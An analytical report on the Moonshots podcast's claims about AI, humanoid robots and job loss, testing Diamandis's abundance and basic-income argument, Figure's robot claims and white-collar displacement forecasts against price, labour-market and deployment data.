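# Moonshots with Peter Diamandis on AI, Jobs and Economic Disruption

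## The show and the argument it began with, 2016 to 2022

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is an American podcast about new technology and what it may do to business, health and work. Its host, Peter Diamandis, trained as a doctor at Harvard and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that awards prizes to teams that solve set technical problems. In *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) credited the foundation with 30 prizes and more than $600 million in purses over three decades. On jobs, the show's position is that AI and robots will take over much of paid work but people will still end up better off, because the things they need will become very cheap and they will get money from sources other than wages.

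The podcast started on October 5, 2022 as *Moonshots & Mindsets*. In his newsletter, *Mindset Monday*, Diamandis told subscribers that he wanted more entrepreneurs to work on humanity's largest problems and promised early episodes with Elon Musk, the motivational speaker Tony Robbins and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Employment was not yet the theme. Metacast's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2022) lists an hour with Musk as the first episode, mostly about removing carbon from the air, with some talk of population collapse. The show later shortened its name and added a second format, in which Diamandis and a regular panel discuss the latest AI news. The other panelists are Salim Ismail, who advises companies through his firm OpenExO; Dave Blundin, who founded the venture capital firm Link Ventures; and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist who runs the AI company Reified.

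The hosts have a financial interest in AI. Diamandis and Blundin run a venture fund, Link Exponential Ventures, which backs AI start-ups. The notes to early episodes list Abundance360, Diamandis's paid summit for executives, as a sponsor, along with two health companies. In March 2026 he also announced a $3.5 million prize, with Google among its backers, for short films that show technology in a hopeful light. The finalists were to present their work at another of his conferences. These interests are a reason to check the show's forecasts of rapid automation against figures collected by others, though they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

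Displacement is the loss of jobs or working hours to machines. Demonetization is Diamandis's word for technology driving the price of a good or service towards zero. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, large enough to cover basic needs. Universal basic services (UBS) would instead provide housing, health care, energy and other essentials free or nearly free. Universal high income (UHI) is Musk's term for a future in which everyone can have almost any good or service they want. All three proposals rest on what this report calls the abundance claim, which is that cheaper goods and services made by AI and robots will make up for the wages people lose to them.

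### The argument of 2016

Diamandis made the argument six years before he started the podcast, in two essays for Singularity Hub, the magazine of a training institute he co-founded. "Why the Cost of Living Is Poised to Plummet in the Next 20 Years" appeared in July 2016, and "If Robots and AI Steal Our Jobs, a Universal Basic Income Could Help" followed that December.

The argument starts from job displacement. The figure of roughly half of all jobs goes back to two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They scored occupations by how far machines might become able to do the tasks, and did not try to predict how many of those jobs employers would cut or how many new ones would appear. Much of the later argument, on the show and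 elsewhere, treats their estimate as a forecast of job losses.

Then come prices. Most of a household's money goes on a handful of necessities, and Diamandis named a technology that would make each of them cheap:

- Transport: people would stop owning cars and hire driverless electric ones by the ride, which does away with the owner's bills for insurance, parking and repairs.
- Housing: much of the price of a home is the price of being near work. Someone who can sleep in a self-driving car, or attend the office in virtual reality, can live where land is cheap. Robots and 3D printers would also lower the cost of building.
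- Food: vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, would sit close to the eater and save on transport and storage.
- Health care: AI would diagnose, robots would operate, and software would make drugs cheaper to discover.
- Education: free online courses would give way to AI tutors, better than most teachers and also free.
- Energy: solar power would keep getting cheaper, and the poorest countries tend to be the sunniest.

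UBI fills the gap that remains, but prices must fall first for the payment to be affordable. Replacing half the country's wages at today's cost of living would require enormous taxes, whereas a modest cheque would be enough if living costs collapsed. The plan therefore depends on the price forecast being accurate.

Diamandis considered money an easier problem than what people would do with themselves. Johnson (2018), in *Diamandis offers his view of the future in Distinguished Speakers Series talk*, reported a lecture at the University at Buffalo in which Diamandis expected machines to take over the work people do to survive and leave them free for work that gives them meaning. He argued, roughly, that nobody dreams of being a cashier. By 2026 he had become gloomier about the transition. Diamandis (2026), in *From UBI to UHI (in three steps)*, wrote that long unemployment "destroys identity,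 erodes mental health" and breeds political radicalism. The two positions are hard to reconcile. A cheque can replace a cashier's job if the job is only a way to get paid, but if people lose their identity along with the job, neither a cheque nor lower prices will restore it.

### Prices at the halfway mark

The 20 years run to July 2036, so the forecast is now just past its halfway point. Crawford, Church and Akin's *CPI Detailed Report* (2016) lists the American consumer price indexes for the month the first essay appeared, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) lists them for October 2026. Dividing the later figures by the earlier ones gives the change in each category.

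Dollar prices alone would be a harsh test, because general inflation raises nearly all prices and pay too. The last column therefore compares each price with average hourly earnings in the private sector. Those earnings rose 48 percent, from $25.69 in July 2016 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016) to $38.00 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). A minus sign means that an hour's pay buys more of the item than it did.

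| Category | Share of consumer spending, Sept. 2026 | Change in price since July 2016 | Change relative to hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | +40% | −5% |
| Shelter | 35% | +50% | +1% |
| Transportation | 17% | +50% | +2% |
| Food | 13% | +42% | −4% |
| Medical care | 8% | +28% | −13% |
| Education | 3% | +33% | −10% |
| Energy | 8% | +74% | +17% |
| Electricity only | 3% | +44% | −3% |
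| Communication | 3% | −7% | −37% |

(Energy overlaps with other rows: transportation includes petrol, for instance.)

All six categories on Diamandis's list cost more dollars than in 2016. Relative to wages the increases are smaller, and an hour's work buys more medicine and education than it did then. But the whole basket takes only 5 percent less working time to buy, a fall of about half a percent a year, which is ordinary and rather slow economic growth. If "plummet" means no more than a halving, a price falling at a steady rate over 20 years would be down about 30 percent by now. Communication has fallen further than that, but nothing else in the table comes close, and communication makes up only 3 percent of consumer spending, compared with 35 percent for shelter.

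The energy row compares a trough with something like a peak. Petrol had fallen by a fifth in the year before July 2016, and in October 2026 it was 37 percent more expensive than a year earlier. Electricity is the fairer test of the solar forecast, and its price has roughly kept pace with pay. The medical figure is approximate because the Bureau later corrected an error in its drug prices for July 2016. It also averages categories that rose at very different rates, such as hospital services (54 percent) and physicians' services (16 percent).

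The index also has a gap that favours Diamandis, because it tracks only what people pay. A student who learns calculus from free videos or a chatbot has received the sort of education Diamandis promised, but an education index built from tuition, textbooks and childcare does not count it. A decade of free maps, translation and tutoring is worth something to almost everybody. But these services do not help people pay their rent, and the 2016 essay was about the cost of living.

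Diamandis has a better defence in his long-held argument that exponential change is barely visible for years and then arrives suddenly, so half of the predicted fall need not come in the first half of the period. Capable AI did come late in the decade, and a forecast that relies on it should perhaps be judged mainly on the second half. But the shelter index would now have to fall steeply, by about 11 percent every year, for shelter to cost half its 2016 price by July 2036.

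The comparison with wages, the more favorable of the two tests, also assumes that people have paid work, whose disappearance is the premise of the argument. Food and medicine became more affordable because pay rose by 48 percent in an economy where employers still needed workers (unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026). Someone living on a fixed payment would have faced the price changes in the dollar column. A basic income of $1,000 a month, set in July 2016 and never adjusted, would have bought in October 2026 what $713 bought at the start. A government can tie the payment to prices, but then the cost of the scheme rises with them, and a falling cost was the reason to think it affordable.

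### Labour, land and licences

The phone bill fell and the rent rose partly because of an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When a factory doubles what each worker produces, it can pay more without charging more. A barber gives about as many haircuts a day as his grandfather did, but his employer still has to match wages elsewhere or lose him, so the price of a haircut goes up. American prices since 2016 fit this well, with durable goods up 15 percent and services up 45 percent. The cost of driving shows the same split. New vehicles rose 22 percent, while the two bills that the driverless taxi was supposed to abolish, repairs and insurance, rose 71 percent and 75 percent.

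Land is different because no technology makes more of it where people want to live, and zoning rules often prevent owners from building more homes on it. Diamandis's answer was that distance would stop mattering. From 2020, video calls rather than virtual reality let millions of office workers stop commuting, but rents across the country still ended up 52 percent higher than in 2016. Remote work did let some people leave expensive cities, but they kept their salaries and bid for houses elsewhere, often ones with space to work.

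In medicine and education, the obstacle is often a licence or degree. Good lectures were free online well before 2016, but students kept paying for degrees because employers ask for them. The law reserves most prescribing and all surgery for people with the right qualification, even if a machine could do the work, so a patient cannot simply choose the cheaper provider.

Diamandis's reply is that the machines have now reached these services. James Altucher, in *The Next Big Pandemic*, describes a 2026 conversation in which Diamandis still had transport, health care and education on the list of things about to demonetize. In the meantime government would send out cheques, of perhaps $3,000 a month, and Altucher's account concedes that inflation would come with them. Musk made the medical version of the case on *Moonshots* in January 2026, when, as Fortune (2026) reported, he predicted that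 Tesla's robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade. (The show had by then spent several episodes on humanoid robots, those of the company Figure included.)

As an answer to Baumol this is sound in principle. His effect holds only while a service needs a person, and a robot's haircut would be priced more like a manufactured good. But lower production costs lead to lower prices only when sellers compete, and in driverless taxis, the one consumer service in which AI has already replaced the worker, fares have so far stayed high. In 2018 Diamandis told his Buffalo audience that an autonomous electric Uber would be five times cheaper than owning a car, and that self-driving cars would be the norm within ten years. In *12 Predictions for 2026*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put the average ride with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, at 31 percent more than an Uber with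 a driver, and demand was still growing. Waymo may well charge less once it has more cars and more rivals.

Licences could disappear, as drivers could, if legislators agree, but that depends more on politics than engineering. The reply is weakest on land. Robots can build a house for less, but they cannot put it on a plot that somebody else already owns. If they made everything else nearly free, households would have more money left to bid against each other for the same well-placed homes, and rent could take a growing share of people's income, including any basic income.

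## Humanoid robots on the show, 2023 to 2026

Building, care and transport can be cheap only if the physical work they require costs very little. Since 2023, *Moonshots* has presented humanoid robots as a way to do that work. These machines have roughly human shape and reach, and are meant to work in places built for people. The show's regular guest on the subject is Brett Adcock, who co-founded the air-taxi company Archer Aviation and started the Californian robot maker Figure in 2022.

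Diamandis has money in Figure. When he interviewed Adcock in March 2025, he said that Bold, one of his venture funds, was an early investor, according to *Humanoid Robots Revolutionizing Industries*, Coconote's machine transcript of the episode. He told the technology journalist John Koetsier the same that year, but didn't say how large the stake was either time. Investors valued Figure at $2.6 billion in early 2024 and $39 billion in September 2025, so early investors have a large paper gain to protect.

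### Adcock's forecasts

When Adcock first appeared on the show, in August 2023 (episode 57), Figure had one working prototype. He planned to lease robots rather than sell them, and to start in warehouses and factories, where tasks are repetitive and workers are scarce. He thought rivals who began with the home had the order wrong. He also predicted 10 billion humanoids within decades, more than one for every person alive. Ray Data Co's *From Sci-Fi to Reality*, a summary of the conversation, notes that Diamandis did not challenge the timetable.

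In August 2024 (episode 116), Adcock showed Figure 02, which had six cameras and three times the computing power of the first model. According to Ray Data Co's *The Man Taking on Tesla in the Race for Humanoid Robots*, he expected a robot to cost under $20,000 at high volume. He now predicted 10 billion robots for 2040, with three to five billion in jobs and the rest doing chores, errands and childcare. Figure was building about one robot a week. One of its robots had just spent several weeks on trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where BMW Group said the robot had successfully placed sheet-metal parts into fixtures.

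Episode 156 was recorded on stage at Diamandis's summit in March 2025. Figure 02 was still the robot on show, and the price had risen to between $20,000 and $30,000. Adcock said his robots were working at BMW every day with "no human intervention no faults no failures". He said that two customers would take 100,000 robots at once if he had them, and that tests in homes would begin that year, starting with his own and his engineers'. He also said he had finished designing Figure 03, which would be 90 percent cheaper. In a question session from the summit, summarised in Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 160* (2025), he said his near-term goal was to ship 100,000 units.

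For episode 229, in February 2026, Diamandis and Blundin visited Figure's headquarters to see Figure 03. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 229* describes more than four minutes of unedited footage of the robot working around a room. The episode's title refers to a "$50T market", a figure that seems to come from Diamandis's frequent estimate that labour is half of a world economy of about $110 trillion. That estimate counts all wages, including those for desk work, as potential revenue for robot makers.

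### Why a human shape, and how Helix moves it

Stairs, door handles and hand drills are all designed for the human body, so a humanoid robot can use them without anyone rebuilding the workplace. In Koetsier's *Humanoid robots in homes by 2026*, Diamandis recalled a friend's objection that a kitchen robot should have more than two arms. Diamandis replied that you could put three humanoids in the kitchen. Adcock argues that if one body can do every job, a single neural network can control it, and what the network learns in one job helps it with the next.

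Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, thinks the humanoid shape is a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that in 15 years, successful robots will have wheels and several arms, though people will still call them humanoids. Conditions in factories partly support his view, since the floors are flat, robots with legs can fall over, and the robots that weld at Spartanburg are industrial arms. Legs and hands are more useful in a house with stairs and a dishwasher, but houses are much harder for the software to handle.

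Figure's software, Helix, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers traditionally wrote a robot's movements as code, which works well if the part is always in the same place, but Helix learns by imitating recorded examples. Adcock said the first version needed only about 500 hours of examples, and by November 2026 Figure had gathered 37.5 million videos for training.

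That first version used two neural networks. The larger one, already trained on pictures and text, interpreted the scene and the instruction several times a second. The smaller, faster one combined that result with the newest camera images and sent commands to the joints. When someone asked for "the desert item", for example, the robot picked up a toy cactus. The link between cacti and deserts came from the language training, so no engineer had to program it.

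The original Helix controlled only the upper body, according to *Helix model offers more adaptability to humanoid robots*. Helix 2 also moves the legs. Lifeboat Foundation's *Brett Adcock* states that a learned controller called System Zero replaced the remaining hand-written code, about 109,000 lines. It learned through reinforcement learning, which is scored trial and error. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026) reports that the whole system runs on board the robot and updates more than 30 joints 200 times a second. Because the robot continuously uses visual input, it can correct its reach when a part has slipped in the bin.

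### Judging a demonstration

A video of a robot folding a towel can be made in three ways. The robot may be autonomous, choosing each movement from what its cameras see. A person may be steering it remotely, which engineers call teleoperation. Or it may be replaying a recorded motion without checking whether the towel is there. Viewers cannot easily tell these apart, but they have very different consequences for jobs, because a steered robot still needs a worker and a replayed motion fails if the towel is moved.

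Adcock said in episode 229 that most competitors' videos relied on steering or replay, and that no other company had run a humanoid on a neural network for more than a minute without a cut. As a competitor, he has a stake in that comparison. Musk made a similar complaint on November 18, 2026, describing a robot that could not find an apple once its table had moved. Five days later, Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 finding an apple after its table had moved, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

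Moving the table is a good test for replay, but it does not rule out a hidden operator, and a clip does not show how many attempts came before it. A success rate over a fixed number of trials is much more useful, and Figure published one in September 2026. Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56 percent, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of footage from those homes, all of which Figure had rented. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. The result is remarkable for robotics, but a household whose robot fails at nearly half its chores still needs a person at home to finish them.

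### The work at BMW

BMW's account of its work with Figure is more modest than Adcock's. In February 2025 he wrote that a "fleet" of Figure robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, reported BMW's spokesman as saying that until some time in March, one robot at a time had practised lifting and placing parts outside production hours. After that, a single robot did a single task in live production. Del Rey also questioned a remark from a conference in early March that the robots were running every day in BMW's largest plant. The same words appear in episode 156.

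Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions. Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the BMW work and avoided the subject on stage in June, according to Temkin's *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (2025). After the pilot ended, Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reported that Figure 02 had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, working ten-hour weekday shifts once it was in full use. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) put the number of robots at two.

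The totals are real, and BMW has since repeated the figure of 30,000 cars, but they are small. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the whole deployment came to less than two-thirds of one person's working year, spent on one task. The robot loaded three pieces of sheet metal at a time, so it made about 30,000 loads, one for each car it "contributed" to. It averaged one load every 150 seconds, while the required cycle was 84 seconds. Some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the line. Figure also lists targets of over 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but doesn't say how often the robot met them.

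Figure reported that the forearm was the part that failed most. Figure 02 had roughly one fault a day, down from one an hour for the first model, according to the 2026 Sourcery interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Reliability was improving quickly, but a robot that stops daily needs someone nearby to restart it.

Figure returned to Spartanburg in 2026 with a harder job. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 will take unsorted parts from large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. The parts lie at different angles, so replaying the same motions would be little use. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration.

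### Homes, output and price in late 2026

Diamandis told Koetsier in 2025 that homes would have test versions of humanoid robots by the end of 2026. Weeks before that deadline, Figure is testing its robots in rented houses and does not sell them to households. Adcock returned to *Moonshots* in November 2026 and said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he would not promise it. He said Figure would not sell the robot until it was safe and reliable. Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, is suing the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has ruled on the claims.

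Output has grown fast from almost nothing. In February 2026 Figure was finishing a robot every three hours and planned to reach one every 30 minutes within months. At the faster rate, a factory running 40 hours a week would build 1,000 robots in about three months. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that Figure reached its 1,000th Figure 03 around the start of November, a year after unveiling the model. Most of them seem to have stayed at the company. Adcock said that month that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its own campus, where they outnumber the staff.

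Koetsier also reported that Figure 03 costs 90 percent less than Figure 02, as Adcock had promised. But that reduction does not establish the price he forecast, because Figure 03 would cost $25,000 to build only if Figure 02 had cost $250,000.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Diamandis often says that a humanoid will work for 40 cents an hour. He assumes a $30,000 robot that leases for $300 a month, like a car, and runs day and night. Car leases are cheap because the car keeps much of its value. Three years of these payments come to $10,800, so the leasing company would have to recover the other $19,200 by selling the used robot. There may not be many buyers, because Figure releases a new design every 12 to 18 months and retired the whole Figure 02 fleet when Figure 03 arrived.

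Spreading the price of a $25,000 robot over three years of 4,000 hours each gives a more cautious estimate of about $2.08 an hour, excluding power and repairs. A robot working at half human speed takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so the cost of replacing an hour of human work is about $4.17.

| Assumptions | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Diamandis's lease, running nonstop at human speed | $0.42 |
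| $25,000 robot, human speed, no supervisor | $2.08 |
| Same robot at half speed, no supervisor | $4.17 |
| Half speed, one $30-an-hour supervisor for five robots | $16.17 |
| Half speed, one $30-an-hour remote operator for each robot | $64.17 |
| Human speed, one $30-an-hour supervisor for 50 robots | $2.68 |

In the fourth row, the supervisor accounts for $12 of the $16.17 hourly cost. Even if Figure gave the robots away, the work would still cost $12 an hour, so software that can run without supervision matters much more than cheaper hardware. Remote operation is the most expensive case, and robotics executives on the podcast All-In in 2026 discussed it as a permanent feature of their products, not a temporary stage.

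Even so, $16 is less than half of average American hourly pay, so an employer could save money. Each robot would displace less than one job, though. Five robots at half speed do the work of two and a half people and need one person to watch them, so they displace one and a half jobs. The effect on prices would be smaller than the effect on jobs. If labour makes up a fifth of what a product costs, cutting its cost from $38 to $16 an hour lowers the total cost by about 12 percent. Prices would approach zero only if robots did nearly all the work along the whole supply chain, almost unsupervised.

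### Ten billion by 2040

If the world had 10,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2025, reaching ten billion in 15 years would take about 20 doublings, or one every nine months. The starting number is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the doubling time. With 100,000 robots, it would be 11 months, and with only the 1,000 Figure 03s built by November 2026, it would be just over seven.

Figure's production has kept up with that pace so far, rising from one robot a week in August 2024 to an average of nearly 20 a week over the past year. Small factories can grow this fast, but half of all the robots in the forecast would have to be built in the last nine months. Those five billion robots, at $25,000 each, would cost $125 trillion, more than the world economy produced in 2025. If the stock doubled every year instead, which would still be extraordinary growth for a heavy machine, there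 would be about 330 million humanoids in 2040, or 3 percent of the forecast.

Adcock replies that robots will build robots, so costs will fall steeply and output will rise steeply. Musk, who shares the forecast of 10 billion robots, told Diamandis in March 2026 that the economy would be ten times larger within a decade. An economy of that size could afford the robots, but the robots are supposed to cause the growth, so the forecast can hold only if much of the growth comes before most of the robots do.

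### Musk's dates for Optimus

Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Fortune (2024) reported his prediction that it would be in production for Tesla's internal use by the end of 2025. In March 2026, he said in episode 239 of Moonshots, *Elon Musk* (2026), that he was still finishing the design of Optimus 3. He expected production to start very slowly that summer and reach high volume around the summer of 2027, with a new design every year.

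The summer has passed, and in November Musk was promising an authentic Optimus demonstration within a month or two. He had forecast a slow start, so this does not prove that he missed the date, but a demonstration is a modest promise several months after production was due to begin. The high-volume target is still more than half a year away. Tesla is planning for it. In Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (episode 220, 2026), Diamandis spoke of eight million square feet of Optimus production at the company's Texas site.

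Musk's boldest timeline also comes from episode 220, in January 2026, when he said Optimus would be better than the best human surgeons in about three years, or by early 2029. Surgery requires more dexterity than housework and a far lower failure rate, and Figure's best published result for housework in unfamiliar homes is 56 percent. Progress could be very fast, since Helix is less than two years old, but a surgical robot would also need clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take years even when the machine works.

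Musk does not expect robots to shrink Tesla's workforce soon. He said in March that about 100,000 people at Tesla build things or manage those who do, and that the company planned no layoffs and would add staff while output per person rose. He expects office work to be automated first because it requires no physical labor.

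## Forecasts of white-collar job loss, 2024 to 2026

Replacing an office worker requires only software, so the show's forecasts for white-collar jobs have much earlier dates than its forecasts for humanoid robots.

Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, appeared on the podcast in August 2024. According to a summary of Moonshots' *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation* (episode 114), he said AI put 300 million full-time jobs at risk and would create 97 million, and that entry-level and outsourced work would go first. The two numbers seem to come from different studies, so they can't be subtracted to get a net loss of about 200 million jobs. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. The World Economic Forum predicted in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, that 97 million new roles would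 appear by 2025 while 85 million disappeared, a net gain.

The June 2025 discussion (episode 176) started from a warning by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, predicted 20 to 40 percent unemployment in some sectors, according to a summary of Moonshots' *AI Experts Debate AI Job Loss, The End of Privacy*. Salim Ismail replied that cash machines did not put bank tellers out of work. That was true for the first few decades, when banks used the savings to open more branches, but teller numbers fell once customers could bank by phone.

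By March 2026, the forecast timelines had shortened to months. The guest on Moonshots episode 236, *Andrew Yang* (2026), was an entrepreneur who ran for US president in 2020 on a promise of basic income. Yang described an unnamed technology chief executive who planned to fire 15 percent of his staff, another 20 percent two years later, and 20 percent again two years after that. Together the cuts would remove 46 percent of the workforce in four years. The panel also discussed Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, whose shares rose 24 percent after it laid off 4,000 people. Yang expected other chief executives to make similar layoffs to protect their own jobs. The rise in Block's share price shows that investors liked the lower costs, but it doesn't show that AI could do the work of the people laid off.

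| Episode | Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114, August 2024 | Mostaque: companies either fully use AI or go out of business | 2030 | Open. A quarter of US workplaces use AI at all |
| 176, June 2025 | Amodei's warning: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open. Unemployment is 4.0 percent |
| 176, June 2025 | Gawdat: 20 to 40 percent unemployment in some sectors | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open |
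| 212, December 2025 | Episode title: "57% Job Automation Risk" | None | Not a forecast of job losses |
| 220, January 2026 | Musk: AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs | None | No job losses on that scale |
| 236, March 2026 | Blundin: job loss in 2026, then "huge" in 2027 | End of 2026 and of 2027 | No layoff wave in 2026. The 2027 half is open |
| 236, March 2026 | Yang: AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and 20 to 50 percent of 70 million could lose their jobs | Spring to autumn 2027 for the "large numbers" | Open. The range is 14 to 35 million people |

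### What the 57 percent measures

The notes to the Moonshots episode *Our Updated AGI Timeline, 57% Job Automation Risk* (2025) give no source for the 57 percent figure in its title. It almost certainly comes from *Agents, robots, and us*, which the McKinsey Global Institute published a week before the recording. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of the hours Americans work, 44 percentage points with software and 13 with robots. McKinsey said this estimate of technical potential was not a forecast of job losses.

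A hypothetical accounts office has ten people who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in all. Software that can do 57 percent of the work takes over 228 hours and leaves 172, enough for 4.3 people. If someone has to spend an hour checking the software's output for every four hours automated, that adds 57 hours, and the office needs 5.7 people. Lower prices may also bring in more customers. If the work then grows by half, the office needs 8.6 people, and if it grows by more than three-quarters, the office needs more than its original ten.

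So the same 57 percent is consistent with the office losing more than half its staff, losing one or two people, or growing. Staffing may also stay the same for years if the office doesn't buy the software. McKinsey's own estimate of the effect on workers is much smaller. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports McKinsey's projection that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation by 2035, about 7 percent of employees at the midpoint.

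### Musk's spreadsheet

Musk gave the show's fullest argument for rapid office automation in episode 220 of Moonshots. He thought AI could already replace about half of the jobs that consist of typing and moving a mouse, but that inertia was delaying the change. He expected companies to carry on as they were until a competitor run entirely by AI forced them to change. A machine-generated summary of the episode attributes a timeline of three to seven years to Musk, but that phrase was Diamandis's, and Musk gave no date.

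Musk expects companies that keep people in the loop to lose to fully automated ones. He drew an analogy to human computers, the people, many of them women, who once filled buildings doing calculations by hand for banks and laboratories. One laptop with a spreadsheet can now outdo them all. He added that a spreadsheet with even a few cells filled in by hand would lose to a fully automatic one.

The job of human computer disappeared, but the spreadsheet had a different effect on the much larger number of people who worked with numbers in offices. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980, around when electronic spreadsheets arrived, and gained about 600,000 accountants. Financial analysis also grew. Once changing an assumption took seconds instead of a day of recalculation, managers asked for many versions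 of a budget instead of one, and somebody had to design them and explain the differences.

Competition did work as Musk describes, in that hardly any company still keeps its ledgers by hand. But the companies that won used spreadsheets and employed more analysts, rather than doing without staff. Amodei has moved towards this view since his warning. Lichtenberg noted that Amodei now cites the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something as it gets cheaper, and has said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job."

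This history is only partly reassuring, because AI can think of the twenty budgets and write the memo about them, which a spreadsheet could not do. The jobs that grew last time are among those most exposed to AI now. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep the work of supervising and checking, and thinks this work will grow as the core task shrinks. Musk's forecast requires AI to become reliable enough that companies can drop most of that checking too, which is the same condition that determined the cost of robot labour.

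### Layoffs and hiring in late 2026

The national figures show no wave of layoffs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported unemployment of 4.0 percent. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged a record low of 195,000 a week in early November.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. People who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a low rate can hide some displacement. But November's largest losses were in sectors where office software is an unlikely cause. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost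 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation.

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of all layoffs at September's rate. The total is 52 times the 4,000 layoffs at Block.

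The count misses companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that AI did not cause, because adopting AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps its own monthly count, said in April that companies were moving the money for these roles into AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. His firm's count peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year.

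Goldman has also tried to model the net effect, including hiring. As of June, it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, or less than 0.1 percent of American jobs over a year. It also estimates that building data centres has pushed construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they offer little to laid-off office workers such as marketing assistants.

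Low adoption explains part of this, and so far Musk is right about inertia. The Census Bureau's survey found that 25.0 percent of American workplaces used AI, with rates above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Another 28.2 percent of workplaces expected to start within six months.

### Young workers

The best evidence of displacement concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

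Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups started at 100, the exposed group is now at 89, which is 19 percent below the other group's 110. This gap is the study's headline figure, but only about half of it comes from falling employment, and the rest comes from growth in the comparison group. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment across all ages grew about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

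Several details suggest that AI is involved. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than firing them. Yang had described this on the show, saying "the easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet". His mobile phone company, Noble Mobile, dropped a search for junior engineers because its technology chief thought AI tools were good enough.

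Critics objected to the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In the revised version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concede that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when the comparison allows for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The first version emphasised a 13 percent decline after adjusting for hiring changes at each firm, while the revision emphasises the unadjusted gap. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they acknowledge that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

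*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a different survey, the government's monthly household survey, to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

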